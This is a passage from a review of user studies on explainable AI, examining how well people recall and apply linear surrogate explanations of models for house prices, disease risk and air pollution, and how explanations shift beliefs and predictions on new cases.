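The payment encouraged this kind of repair, because the bonus for each part of the recall test, at most 15 pence, depended on how well the typed factors predicted the prices of 100 houses. Somebody who typed in a half-remembered intercept as they remembered it would have earned less than somebody who adjusted it until the prices looked right. The test therefore partly measured the ability to build a formula that works.

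A more serious difficulty is that the Global group, like the Local group, had to state factors it had never seen, because it had to give separate factors for small and large houses. Bo and colleagues define recall as closeness to the factors of the participant's own type of explanation, but they don't explain how to score a Global participant's answer about large houses. The only true intercepts listed with the results are −$1,040,000 for all houses, −$697,000 for small ones and −$1,660,000 for large ones. Of these, −$697,000 is the one shown on the Subglobal screens.

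If everyone's answers were scored against these three values, even people with perfect memory would be scored as having large errors. The next table assumes that the Global intercept was −$1,040,000 and that each participant typed exactly what the screen had shown.

| Explanation | Error for small houses | Error for large houses |
|---|---|---|
| Subglobal | $0 | $0 |
| Incremental | $220,000 | $370,000 |
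| Global | $343,000 | $620,000 |

Under this scoring, the Local group would have done even worse, because the intercept on its screen for the small old house was +$396,000, more than a million dollars away from −$697,000. Much of the $456,000 would then come from differences between the explanations. The Incremental group's slight lead over Subglobal would also be more impressive than it looks, because the scoring would have put the Incremental group at a disadvantage. If Bo and colleagues instead scored each group against its own factors wherever it had them, the Global group's poor result is hard to explain, since those participants saw the same five numbers 30 times.

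Feedback may partly explain that puzzle. After each house, the Global group saw the forest's price, which was often far from the surrogate's. Participants who tried to make sense of the gap may have gradually shifted from the factors on the screen to ones that fitted the prices better. If so, a simple but unfaithful explanation is hard to remember because the prices people see keep contradicting it, and counting its factors would not measure that difficulty. The paper reports nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

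In interviews before the main study, a student said that the Incremental explanation "would be easier for me to remember because there are fewer numbers". The main study showed no significant advantage for Incremental over Subglobal on any factor. This may be because Incremental had only two fewer numbers than Subglobal's ten, or because 160 people split between four groups were too few to reveal a small difference.

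Participants also took the recall test directly after the last house, only minutes after seeing the factors, so the experiment did not measure what they would have known a week later. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the learning time was short and suggest a longer study. They expect that with more practice the Subglobal group would improve too, though perhaps by less.

### Prediction with the factors hidden

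The differences in prediction were clearer. The table gives the average errors, with the groups combined as in the paper. The figure for the better groups on large houses is a correction, explained below.

| Task | Better groups | Worse groups | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's price, factors hidden | Subglobal and Incremental: $134,200 | Global and Local: $231,600 | 42% |
| Forest's price, factors in view | all except Global: $66,000 | Global: $145,100 | 55% |
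| Forest's price, factors hidden | all except Global: $172,600 | Global: $270,100 | 36% |
| Forest's price for large houses, factors hidden | Subglobal and Incremental: $188,200 | Global and Local: $292,800 | 36% |

The paper gives much smaller percentages because it divides the difference in error by the average house price. For the third result, it divides about $97,000 by $589,800 and reports "16.5% lower error". (That average price is about $50,000 higher than the mean that OpenML, an online collection of data sets, gives for all the King County sales, presumably because the study used more large houses.) As a share of the Global group's own error, the reduction was more than a third, so the paper's percentages make the effects look less than half as large as they were.

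The last row of the table needed a correction because the published numbers are inconsistent. Bo and colleagues report that on large houses the Subglobal and Incremental groups had an average error of $104,600, against $292,800 for the comparison group. They also give the difference as $104,600, but those two averages differ by $188,200. Most likely somebody entered the difference in place of the average, in which case the correct average is $292,800 − $104,600 = $188,200.

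Two checks support this. The paper describes the result as "17.7% less error", and $104,600 is 17.7% of the average house price, so it must be the difference. Reading $104,600 as the Subglobal and Incremental groups' average error on large houses would also contradict the other results. Participants generally did worse on large houses than on small ones, so these two groups' average error over all houses should have been no higher than $104,600. The Local group would then have needed an error of about $309,000 to bring the average of the three better groups up to $172,600, but the Global group had the largest error, at $270,100.

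The comparison group is also unclear, because the sentence mentions only Local while the label on the average includes both Local and Global. Elsewhere the paper ranks Local above Global on large houses, so if $292,800 is the average for both groups, the advantage over Local alone was smaller than $104,600.

With the factors in view, the Local group did about as well as the Subglobal and Incremental groups. When the factors were hidden, its average over all houses was still about the same as theirs, and better than that of the Global group, which had a single stable formula to learn. This is surprising because the formula the Local group saw for one house was no guide to the next. Bo and colleagues had predicted that this group would do worst.

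The Local participants had no general set of factors to remember, so they probably learned from the forest's and their surrogate's prices, which were usually close together. The study had no group that got feedback without an explanation, and the Local group is the closest to one. If we treat it as that group, the Subglobal and Incremental factors added little to what people would have learned about ordinary houses anyway, and the Global factors may have done harm. The comparison is loose because Local explanations could also have taught people something, such as which attributes tend to matter.

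An earlier study had the control group that this one lacks, and it suggests that showing people factors can make their guesses worse. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), whose table of factors inspired the one in the house-price study, asked people to guess what a linear model would predict for New York apartments. Some could see the model's weights, and others had seen only its predictions. People who could see two weights guessed best, while those who could see eight did worse than people who had never seen any. The house-price study's four weights and large negative intercept fall somewhere between the two-weight and eight-weight versions, so it isn't obvious that they help even while people can look at them.

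A rough calculation supports this for the Global group. According to OpenML, the sale prices have a standard deviation of $367,127. If they followed a bell curve, always answering with the average price would give an average error of about $293,000. The real figure should be lower, because a few very expensive houses inflate the standard deviation. The Global group's average error was $270,100, so they may have done no better than someone who gave the same answer 30 times, although the experiment used a different mix of houses and the forest's prices are not the sale prices.

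These averages probably understate what people knew by the end, because they cover all 30 houses, including the first few, when participants had hardly seen the explanation. Accuracy changed significantly over the session, and the last ten houses would have better shown what people had learned.

On large houses, the Subglobal and Incremental groups did have a lasting advantage over the Local group. The Local explanations were much closer to the forest's prices for these houses (off by $47,000, against $85,100 and $87,700 for the other two), so faithfulness can't explain the advantage. The higher prices of large houses can't explain it either, since all the groups drew on the same set of houses. This is the best evidence in the study that people retained something from an explanation after it was removed.

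People may have remembered something simpler than a second set of factors. The Subglobal and Incremental explanations showed that houses above 2,500 square feet follow different rules, and this alone could have made people look more carefully at the price of each large house. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that such a hint can matter. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, apparently because the numbers distracted them from the odd layout. When an on-screen note marked the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. Testing a group that saw the 2,500-square-foot cutoff but no factors would have shown how much of the advantage in the house-price study came from the hint.

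When the factors were hidden, the Incremental group, like the Global group, took about 47 seconds per house, compared with 56 seconds in the other two groups. This fits the idea that Incremental participants had less to retrieve, but they may also have skipped the changes and used the base factors for every house. Doing so would have made little difference to their accuracy on houses near 3,100 square feet.

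### Whether atypical houses are harder to remember

Participants' predictions were worse for large houses than for small ones, and recall of the intercept also differed significantly between the parts of the test. These results do not necessarily show that people remember the factors for atypical cases less well, because the two groups of houses differ in several ways that would produce larger errors in dollars even if memory were equally good.

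Large houses cost more, so the same percentage error is larger in dollars. A 10 per cent error is $40,000 on a house worth $400,000 and $90,000 on one worth $900,000. The intercepts have the same problem in the Subglobal explanation, where a 10 per cent error is about $70,000 for small houses and $166,000 for large ones.

The larger intercept results mostly from steeper weights. Wang and colleagues give the Subglobal weight for living area as $63,000 per thousand square feet in small houses and $240,000 in large ones. At the dividing line of 2,500 square feet, this difference alone would make large houses $442,500 more expensive than small ones, so the intercept must offset most of that amount. In their own study of related models, Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring values from the average and scoring recall as a percentage, but they did not repeat the comparison between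 typical and atypical cases.

The surrogate's own errors also affect predictions of the forest's price. Someone who recalled the Subglobal factors perfectly would still be off by an average of $35,100 on small houses and $85,100 on large ones. Estimates of the surrogate's price are not affected by these errors, and they were also worse for large houses. But they are also in dollars, so their errors may be larger partly because large houses have higher prices.

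The experiment also didn't test whether people forget atypical cases because they meet them rarely. About 27 per cent of the houses in the full data are large. This share can be calculated from the faithfulness results, because the Global surrogate's average error of $68,400 lies 27 per cent of the way from its error on small houses to its error on large ones. Bo and colleagues chose 50 small and 50 large houses and drew 30 at random for each participant, so people saw roughly 15 of each kind and large houses weren't rare. This was a sensible way to get enough data on both groups, but a user who meets one large house for every three small ones might remember the factors for large houses worse than these participants did.

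Both groups saw the same number of houses, but the Incremental group had more practice with some of its factors. A Subglobal participant used each set of factors for about 15 houses. An Incremental participant used the base factors for all 30, because the formula for large houses includes them, and the changes for about 15. If the Incremental group did remember its factors better, the cause could be the extra repetition or the smaller number of things to learn. Which of these is the cause hardly matters to a designer, since both advantages come with the format, but it does matter for a theory of memory and for predicting how the format would do with several groups of atypical cases.

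The statistical analysis offers one way around the difference in scale by testing whether the gap between small and large houses depended on the type of explanation. For recall of the intercept, the gap did not depend significantly on the type, so the Incremental group's lead was not clearly larger for the factors of large houses, which the format was meant to make easier to remember. For predictions of the forest's price, the gap did depend on the type, in line with the Subglobal and Incremental groups' better results on large houses. The special benefit for atypical cases therefore appeared in people's price predictions, with no sign of it in the factors they could state.

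These results don't show which of the theories of memory discussed earlier is right, because Bo and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not their direction. They also give no separate results on whether people remembered the gist, such as that a bathroom adds more to the price of a large house.

Bo and colleagues' modelling work suggests a better setting for comparing typical and atypical cases. They also fitted explanations to a model that predicts the risk of heart disease, dividing patients into the two groups at age 58. The Subglobal surrogate was about equally faithful to both, with an error of 15.3 percentage points in the typical group and 15.8 in the atypical one. Risk also can't exceed 100 per cent, whereas a house can cost millions. Larger errors on atypical patients would therefore be easier to attribute to memory or arithmetic, but Bo and colleagues tested people only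 on house prices.

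## Experiments on carrying an explanation over to other models and to cases it does not cover

People who use one AI model often use others like it. A nurse who has learned roughly how a model predicts diabetes may start using one that predicts heart disease. Remembering the diabetes model will help the nurse where the two models agree but mislead the nurse where they differ. Wang and colleagues designed explanations for this situation and tested whether people could recall the factors of both models. Other researchers have studied what people do when nobody tells them which cases an explanation applies to.

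### Relating one model's factors to another's

Wang and colleagues treat the factors of a linear explanation as a list of numbers. If w_O is the list for the original model and w_T is the list for the target model, which the person meets second, then

w_T = A·w_O + b

Here b is a list of amounts to add and A is a grid of multipliers (a matrix). Mathematicians call this an affine transformation. Different choices of A and b suit different kinds of related models:

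| What differs | A | b | What the reader learns, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group of cases | leaves every factor as it is | a change for each factor | living area adds $120,000 more per thousand square feet in large houses |
| The task | one multiplier for each factor | zero | age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes |
| The attributes | converts one set of attributes into the other | zero | a day one degree warmer tends to have 0.7 units less air pressure |

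The top row is the Incremental explanation of house prices, which Wang and colleagues did not test again.

As with house prices, an algorithm fits both sets of factors together, and a penalty keeps the relationship between them simple. For models with different tasks, the penalty on each multiplier is its distance from 1, which encourages factors to stay the same. This penalizes increases more than proportional decreases. A factor five times larger in the second model has a multiplier of 5 and a penalty of 4, while a factor five times smaller has a multiplier of 0.2 and a penalty of only 0.8. Swapping the two models could therefore change which factors the explanation shows as equal. People may similarly misread multipliers, because 0.2 looks closer to 1 than 5 does, so the screens used labels such as "5× Smaller".

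The simpler relationship reduced faithfulness very little. For the two disease models, the linked surrogates accounted for as much of the variation in the models' outputs as separate surrogates did (72 per cent for diabetes and 74 per cent for heart disease). For air pollution, they accounted for 88 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for separate surrogates.

### An average in place of the intercept

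As described earlier, all these explanations measure each value from its average. This centring removes the intercept in one step. If w·x means every weight times its value, added up, then

output = w·x + intercept

average output = w·(average x) + intercept

Subtracting one line from the other removes the intercept and leaves

output = w·(x − average x) + average output

One of the tutorial screens explained a prediction of PM2.5, the concentration of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, in micrograms per cubic metre. Nitrogen dioxide was at 118, 33 above its average, which added 32 to the prediction. Carbon monoxide was far above average and added 148. Sulphur dioxide and ozone were below average and lowered the prediction by 2.8 and 12, and wind speed added 0.1. Adding these contributions to the average prediction of 199 gave 364, while the AI model predicted 377.

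Centring also makes recall of the constant a fairer test than it was in the house-price study, because people have less reason to adjust the constant to make up for a wrong weight. With centred values, a wrong weight makes predictions too high on one side of the average and too low on the other, so changing the constant does little to correct the errors.

People need to know the averages to use this format, a drawback that the experiments did not measure. For example, to use the weight for nitrogen dioxide, a person has to know that the average is 85. Participants never had to remember the averages, because they stayed on the screen even when the factors did not. Somebody predicting air pollution without the screen would need the five averages as well as the six factors.

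### Two examples of transfer

In the explanation that moved from diabetes to heart disease, body mass index (BMI) had about the same influence on both risks. Age was 1.6 times more influential for heart disease. Average blood sugar was 5.1 times less influential and worked in the opposite direction, which the screen marked with a red "(Opp)". The next table combines these multipliers with invented weights for diabetes, in percentage points of risk:

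| | Diabetes weight | Multiplier | Heart disease weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI, per point | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Age, per year | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Average blood sugar, per point | 10.2 | −1/5.1 | −2.0 |

For a patient who is 5 BMI points, 10 years and 1 point of blood sugar above average, the diabetes model predicts a risk 5 + 5 + 10.2 = 20.2 points above average. The heart disease model predicts a risk 5 + 8 − 2 = 11 points above average. Someone who uses the diabetes weights for heart disease will get 20.2, nearly twice the right answer. General knowledge wouldn't correct the error, because doctors regard high blood sugar as a risk factor for heart disease, while in the explanation of the heart disease model it slightly lowers the predicted risk.

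When two models predict the same thing from different attributes, the reader needs to know how the attributes are related. One pollution model used air pressure and another used temperature. In the tutorial, the pressure model's weight was −1.8, and each extra degree of temperature went with 0.7 units less pressure. Since both explanations should give the same prediction for the same day, the temperature model's weight must be −1.8 × −0.7 ≈ 1.3. In general, if a matrix M turns the second model's attribute values into the first model's, the second model's weights are w_T = Mᵀ·w_O, where w_O is the first model's weights. The same method can relate a weight for BMI to separate weights for height and body weight, but only approximately, because BMI is not a linear combination of the two.

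### Recall of the second model's factors

Wang and colleagues ran one experiment on related tasks, with 400 people who had passed a screening, and one on related attributes, with 222. Both used health risks and air pollution in Beijing. In the task experiment, the pollution models predicted PM2.5 and PM10, which also includes particles up to 10 micrometres across. Each participant worked on one of these applications, with one model as the first and its relative as the second. Everyone got the ordinary linear explanation for the first model's cases. For the second model's cases, they got one of the following:

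- no explanation
- the first model's explanation (in the task experiment only)
- a separate explanation of the second model
- a transfer explanation, which showed the first model's factors and how to change them

That makes about 50 people per type of explanation and application in the task experiment, and 37 in the attributes experiment. Participants saw 20 cases, split at random between the two models, on the same three pages as in the house-price study. They therefore saw only about ten cases for each model before the recall test. The test took place in the same session, which lasted about 70 minutes.

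In the recall test, participants typed in the factors of both models. The score was the logarithm of the percentage error, so an improvement from 2 to 1 per cent counted as much as one from 200 to 100 per cent. In the example above, someone who entered the diabetes model's weights for the heart disease model would have errors of 0 per cent on BMI, 37.5 per cent on age and 610 per cent on blood sugar.

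The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about the second model's factors. In the task experiment, the transfer group recalled them better than every other group according to the text, but the table of findings ranks only the group without an explanation lower and the other three as equal. In the attributes experiment, errors were significantly lower with the transfer explanation according to the text, but the table ranks it as equal to the separate explanation for health risk.

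The significance tests can't show whether a transfer explanation works better than a separate one. The type of explanation had a significant effect in both applications of both experiments, but poor results from the group without an explanation could produce that effect on their own. If the transfer explanation beat a separate one anywhere in the attributes experiment, it must have been on air pollution, where the overall effect only just passed the corrected threshold (p = .0105, with a limit of .0114). The safest reading is that people recall a model's factors better if they have seen an explanation of it, as one would expect. The evidence that they recall them better from a transfer explanation than from a separate one is weak.

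The recall result for the group that had only the first model's explanation is puzzling. The paper says these people had to adapt the first model's factors to the second model's cases, which would mean they matched the other groups at recalling factors they had never seen. But a caption to the tutorial screens suggests that they saw tables for both models. In that case, they had as much material to draw on as the group with a separate explanation.

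Copying the first model's factors would have worked well for air pollution. On the tutorial screen, the multipliers from PM2.5 to PM10 were 1.1 for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and the average prediction, and 1 for everything else. After rounding, every weight looked the same for both models, and only the average changed, from 199 to 228. In the tutorial's example, a person who used the PM2.5 factors for PM10 would have answered 364 instead of 395, which is 8 per cent too low, and the study accepted answers within 10 per cent as correct. The pollution task therefore hardly distinguishes people who remembered the second model from people who assumed it was the same as the first. The groups' scores could still differ clearly, because on a logarithmic scale the gap between errors of 9 and 3 per cent is as large as the gap between 90 and 30.

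The transfer explanation had a clearer advantage when Wang and colleagues asked how the two models' factors were related. In the task experiment, participants rated how much bigger or smaller each factor was for the second model, and the transfer group was the most accurate. However, this group had seen the multipliers, while the others had to work out the answer from two remembered factors. Knowing the relationship helps someone who moves between models, but a person can know that age counts 1.6 times as much in one model as in the other without remembering either weight.

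In the health application of the task experiment, the type of explanation given for the second model also significantly affected how well people recalled the first model's factors (p = .0077). Practice may be the reason, because the transfer explanation shows those factors on all 20 cases, while a separate explanation shows them on only about ten.

In the task experiment, participants with the transfer explanation also predicted the second model's surrogate more accurately than the other groups did. However, the analysis pools predictions made with the factors hidden and in view. Seeing the factors helped a lot, but the analysis does not test whether the transfer explanation's advantage remained when the factors were hidden.

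### Copying the first model's factors

Two smaller studies, in which Wang and colleagues had 16 and 14 students think aloud, show most clearly what people do without an explanation of the second model. One student used the first disease's factors to work out predictions for the second disease. Another copied all the factors from one table to the other by position, even for attributes that only one of the models used. A third tried to keep the factors within about 10 per cent because there was "not a huge difference".

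Copying weights by position can cause large errors. For example, if temperature replaces pressure in the table and someone copies pressure's weight of −1.8, the sign is wrong, because temperature's true weight is about 1.3. However, the evidence of copying comes from observations of a few students, and no count of how many people copied is reported for the main experiments.

Three students who had a separate explanation still mistakenly assumed that attributes with similar weights must be related. Others found two sets of numbers a burden, and one said that "after a while, I probably couldn't remember anymore". Of the 11 students who used the transfer explanation for related attributes, six found its grid of multipliers clear, but two, one studying public administration and the other nursing, did not understand it.

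### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People also overextend a single model's explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people in the UK four types of explanation of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease:

- feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relies on each attribute overall
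- a decision surface, a map of how the prediction changes as two attributes vary
- a counterfactual, such as the glucose and BMI values that would have given a low-risk prediction
- the model itself, which was either a formula with its weights or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart of importance does not show whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the correct answer to a statement about that was "cannot infer".

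People did quite well on what the explanations contained, with 85 per cent correct for the decision surface, 68 for feature importance, 53 for the counterfactual and 50 for the model itself. On what the explanations left out, they did best with the counterfactual, at 39 per cent. The paper's regression results imply about 27 per cent for the model itself, 24 for the decision surface and 20 for feature importance. Random guessing would score 33 per cent, so most people were answering from something they believed rather than guessing. For feature importance and the model itself, people who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly.

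Part of the effect may come from participants' reluctance to say that a question has no answer. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average. In ordinary use, though, people are not given that option.

The explanations stayed on the screen throughout, so people misread them rather than misremembered them. Relying on memory could make these errors worse, because a person who recalls that BMI was important can no longer check whether the chart showed the direction of its effect. Linear weights do show direction, but readers can still infer things the weights don't show. Xuan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from local explanations, whose weights change from case to case.

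### Changed beliefs, and their spread to another market

An explanation of a model can also change what people believe about the world. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured this by asking people for their own judgements before, during and after they used an AI model. They did not ask anyone to recall the model's factors, so their evidence on memory is indirect.

In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. They could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger, who would either return 20 or keep everything. For each of ten borrowers, they saw ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness, and decided whether to lend. They then made 20 decisions with an AI model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw coloured bars, produced by LIME, showing how each trait contributed to it.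 Finally, everyone judged the original ten borrowers again without help. Nobody got feedback during the study, so whatever people learned came from the model.

Bauer and colleagues used people's decisions to estimate how much weight they gave each trait. While people could see the bars, the weight on competitiveness, which the model counted against a borrower, rose by 240 per cent, and the weight on patience rose by 95 per cent. When they could no longer see the bars, the weights were still 149 and 59 per cent above where they started, so about three-fifths of each change remained. Predictions alone had no significant lasting effect.

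The result was different for agreeableness, the trait people had relied on most. The bars showed that it hardly mattered, and people gave it 45 per cent less weight while the bars were visible, but then they went back to their old view.

The lasting changes made people's decisions worse. In the final round, the group that had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5 per cent of the time, against 62.7 per cent for the group that had seen only predictions. Both groups had begun at about 60 per cent. People already distrusted very competitive borrowers too much, and the explanation strengthened that distrust. They seem to have remembered one striking weight and overlooked the other traits that could outweigh it.

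The second study comes closer to testing factor recall, because participants had to state amounts. Bauer and colleagues asked 153 German property experts how much, in euros per square metre, three attributes add to an apartment's listing price: its city (Frankfurt or Cologne), a balcony, and the share of Green party voters in the district. The experts then priced eight apartments with no aid, with an AI model's predictions, or with the predictions and each attribute's contribution to them (calculated by SHAP, another popular method). Afterwards they stated the three amounts again.

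Experts who had seen explanations changed their estimates by €299 on average, compared with about €166 in each of the other groups, and the changes were towards the model's figures. Explanations had more influence when they agreed with the expert about whether an attribute raises or lowers the price. In a regression predicting the new belief from the old belief and the explanation, the explanation had a weight of 0.47 when the two agreed and 0.30 when they disagreed. For beliefs that experts had held with confidence, the weights were 0.45 and 0.15.

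This kind of bias is hard to tell apart from forgetting. An expert who gave nearly the same amount as before may have forgotten the model's figure, or may have remembered it and thought it was wrong. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask participants both what the model uses and what they themselves believe.

At the end, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. Nobody had seen a prediction or an explanation for it. The average estimates, in euros per square metre, were:

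| Share of Green voters | No aid | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,752 | 5,141 | 3,140 |
| High | 5,231 | 4,600 | 6,092 |
| Difference | 479 | −541 | 2,952 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown that a high share of Green voters adds about €652 and a low share takes off about €613, a difference of €1,265. In Chemnitz, where apartments are far cheaper, the experts who had seen these explanations allowed for a difference more than twice as large. The exact size is uncertain because the explanation group had 59 experts, so each of its averages comes from perhaps 20 to 30 people, and the effect for a high share was significant only at the 10 per cent level. But the effect in Chemnitz came from the experts who had changed their belief about Green voters most, which supports the idea that they had carried the belief over from the other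 two cities.

Bauer and colleagues treat this as overgeneralisation because the pattern came from a different market. However, the three groups' estimates for Chemnitz were about equally far from the actual prices, with no significant difference, so the data do not show that carrying the pattern over made estimates less accurate.

### Telling justified transfer from overgeneralisation

Carrying a factor over is justified if the second model uses it in the same way, and is overgeneralisation if it does not. In the disease example, a person who copies all the diabetes weights is right about BMI and wrong about age and blood sugar. Averaging the error over all the factors hides this difference. A study could show it by scoring the factors that stay the same and those that change separately, but Wang and colleagues report only how the groups differed overall.

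As with small and large houses, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. If the true weight for age is 0.8, answers of 0.5 and 1.1 are equally far off, but only 0.5 is the diabetes weight. A simple measure of copying is

pull = (answer − true weight) / (first model's weight − true weight)

The pull is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a copied one. An answer of 0.6 gives (0.6 − 0.8) / (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.67, so it lies two-thirds of the way towards the diabetes weight. One such answer could be a coincidence, but if a group's answers shift towards the first model's weights on most of the factors whose weights differ, its members are probably carrying those weights over. The pull is undefined where the two weights are equal, which is appropriate because copying gives the correct answer there.

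Wang and colleagues used a measure of this kind for predictions. It compares a person's answer with what each model's explanation would give for the case:

score = log(distance from the wrong model's answer) − log(distance from the right model's answer)

Suppose the right answer for a patient's heart disease risk is 41 per cent, and using the diabetes factors would give 50 per cent. A person who answers 48 is 2 points from the wrong model's answer and 7 from the right one, so the score is negative. In the task experiment, the transfer explanation moved people's answers towards the right model's. The paper's text reports the same for air pollution in the attributes experiment, but no effect of explanation type there met the paper's threshold for significance.

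The score is informative only if the two models give clearly different answers, so overgeneralisation should be tested on cases where they disagree strongly. In the pollution tutorial the models' answers were 364 and 395, which are close enough that ordinary arithmetic errors could move a person's answer closer to either. A study also needs cases where the models agree, because a person who treats every new model as unrelated to the last will never overgeneralise but will have to relearn all the shared factors.

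## Experiments that take the explanation away and test people on new cases

To find out what people learned from an explanation, most researchers show them some explained cases, take the explanations away, and ask them to predict the model's output for new cases. This reveals less about memory than asking them to recall the explanation's factors would, but it also works for explanations of text and images, which often have no short list of weights to recall.

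### Training with explanations and testing without them

Because a visible explanation can give the answer away, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compare two groups on new cases that come without explanations:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training on the same cases without them

A utility of 1 means that the explanations added nothing.

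Experiments with this basic design have covered very different models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of two models, one that labels movie reviews as positive or negative and one that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Arora and colleagues used hotel reviews and tested BERT, a neural network for text, as well as the linear model described earlier. Colin and colleagues ran three experiments on image classifiers, with about 30 people in each group. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people whether a simulated app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 5. Another group read causal explanations, for example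 that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, using the most successful explanation in each row. Guessing would score about 50.

| Study | What the model judged | No explanations | Best explanation | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | movie reviews and incomes | 69.7 | 75.4 | no |
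| Arora and colleagues | hotel reviews (BERT) | 57.1 | 60.5 | no |
| Colin and colleagues | huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 84.1 | yes |
| Colin and colleagues | leaves of two plant families | 78.6 | 86.3 | yes |
| Colin and colleagues | two species of fox | 58.8 | 62.6 | no |
| Warren and colleagues | drinkers | 59.0 | 63.6 | yes |

The figures for the image classifiers come from the last of three sessions, while the significance tests cover all three. The figures for hotel reviews and drinkers include predictions from the training phase, but participants always made these before seeing the explanation for that case. Picking the best explanation inflates the results, since the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. Even so, the gain is between 3 and 8 points in every row but one.

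Hase and Bansal had no separate control group. Each person studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement to the explanations, but Colin and colleagues object that people may also improve because they see everything twice. The second look probably had little effect, since people also had one with the other four types of explanation, and their accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +0.9 points.

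The clearest success was LIME on the income model, with a gain of 11.3 points (p = .014). But this figure combines the unaided test with one in which people could see a case's explanation while predicting the output for an altered version of that case. On the unaided test alone, LIME's gain across both models was 5.7 points (p = .20). Each combination of model and explanation had only about four people, and the 11.3-point gain was the largest of ten. The gain is therefore weak evidence that people kept LIME's weights in mind.

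The drinking study had larger groups and a proper control. People who saw counterfactual explanations scored 4.6 points higher than the control group (p = .003), while those who saw causal explanations scored in between and did not differ significantly from either group. Warren and colleagues report these averages only for the 40 training cases and 40 test cases combined. But the differences between the groups did not change significantly between phases, so some of the benefit probably lasted after the explanations stopped. The most recent experiment with this design, the 2026 *CoAX* study described earlier, had similar results, with a significant lasting benefit in one of six comparisons.

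### How much of the failure is forgetting

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the explanations. Later researchers treated this as a flaw in the test and changed the design so that participants had to remember less. Arora and colleagues gave people one test review after every two training reviews, instead of leaving all the tests to the end. They also let participants edit each review and watch the model's output change, so the average participant saw its outputs for about 225 different texts during the session. Participants still predicted the models' outputs no better with explanations than without, even when the model was linear.

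Colin and colleagues went further and gave participants a "reservoir" to consult during the test, to limit the load on memory. The largest gain in the table therefore comes from a study in which people had little need to remember anything. In the same study's fox task, none of the six explanation methods helped significantly, even though participants had the reservoir.

People predicted the hotel-review models and the fox classifier poorly even when they had little to remember, so forgetting can't be the whole reason for these failures. The explanations probably never gave them a rule that worked on new cases.

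Forgetting does seem to matter when explanations contain many numbers. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, piloted their experiment on 80 computer science students, using a model that predicts diabetes from purely numerical attributes. The students struggled to recall what they had learned and apply it to new cases, partly because the numerical thresholds changed from case to case. For the main study, Mindlin and colleagues switched to predicting incomes from mostly categorical attributes, such as occupation. This suited their aim of comparing two ways to present explanations, but it also removed much of the difficulty people face in remembering an explanation of house prices.

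### Why an explanation of one case may not help with the next

An explanation of a single case covers only what is in that case. One movie review in Hase and Bansal's study called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model labelled it positive. LIME explained this label with an intercept of 0.91 and five words whose weights were all smaller than 0.04. In an altered version of the review, three of those words were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". Removing the three weights would lower the total by less than 0.12, so a reader would expect the label to stay positive, but it changed to negative. The explanation had no weights for the new words. Participants could see the explanation while they answered, so forgetting it would not account for a wrong prediction.

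Anchor, another method in the same study, looks for a condition under which the model almost always gives the same output. For this review, the condition was that the word "bittersweet" appears. A person could remember that rule and still not know what the model will do with a review that lacks the word.

Numerical attributes cause a different problem, because the value at which one attribute changes the output usually depends on the others. Suppose an app classifies drinkers as over the limit when their weight in kilograms is less than 15 times the units they drank. John weighs 70 kilograms and drank 5 units, so he is over the limit (70 is less than 75). A counterfactual explanation would be that he would have been under the limit with 4 units. A reader who concludes that 4 units are fine and 5 are too many will be wrong about a person of 90 kilograms who drank 5, and about one of 55 kilograms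 who drank 4. The explanation gives a threshold for people of John's weight but doesn't show how the threshold changes with weight. The full rule contains a single number, 15, and would be easier to remember than a separate threshold for each weight.

Warren and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. Between the training and test phases, people became more accurate on cases decided by the drinker's gender or by whether the stomach was full or empty, but not on cases decided by units of alcohol, weight or drinking time. Gender and stomach fullness each had only two values, so there was no threshold to learn. The improvement did not depend significantly on the type of explanation, so it probably came from practice.

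Explanations of image classifiers often highlight the regions that influenced the model. Colin and colleagues argue that this tells people where to look but not what to look for. Their husky-and-wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, which people can spot and name after a few highlighted pictures. A highlight on a fox's ear is less helpful, because it doesn't show whether the ear's shape matters, or which shape counts towards which species. They measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that explanations were less useful when the regions were more alike. This evidence comes from only three tasks, which may differ in other ways. Lack of faithfulness doesn't seem to be why some explanations were less useful, because on the husky and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods had among the best scores on a standard measure of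 faithfulness.

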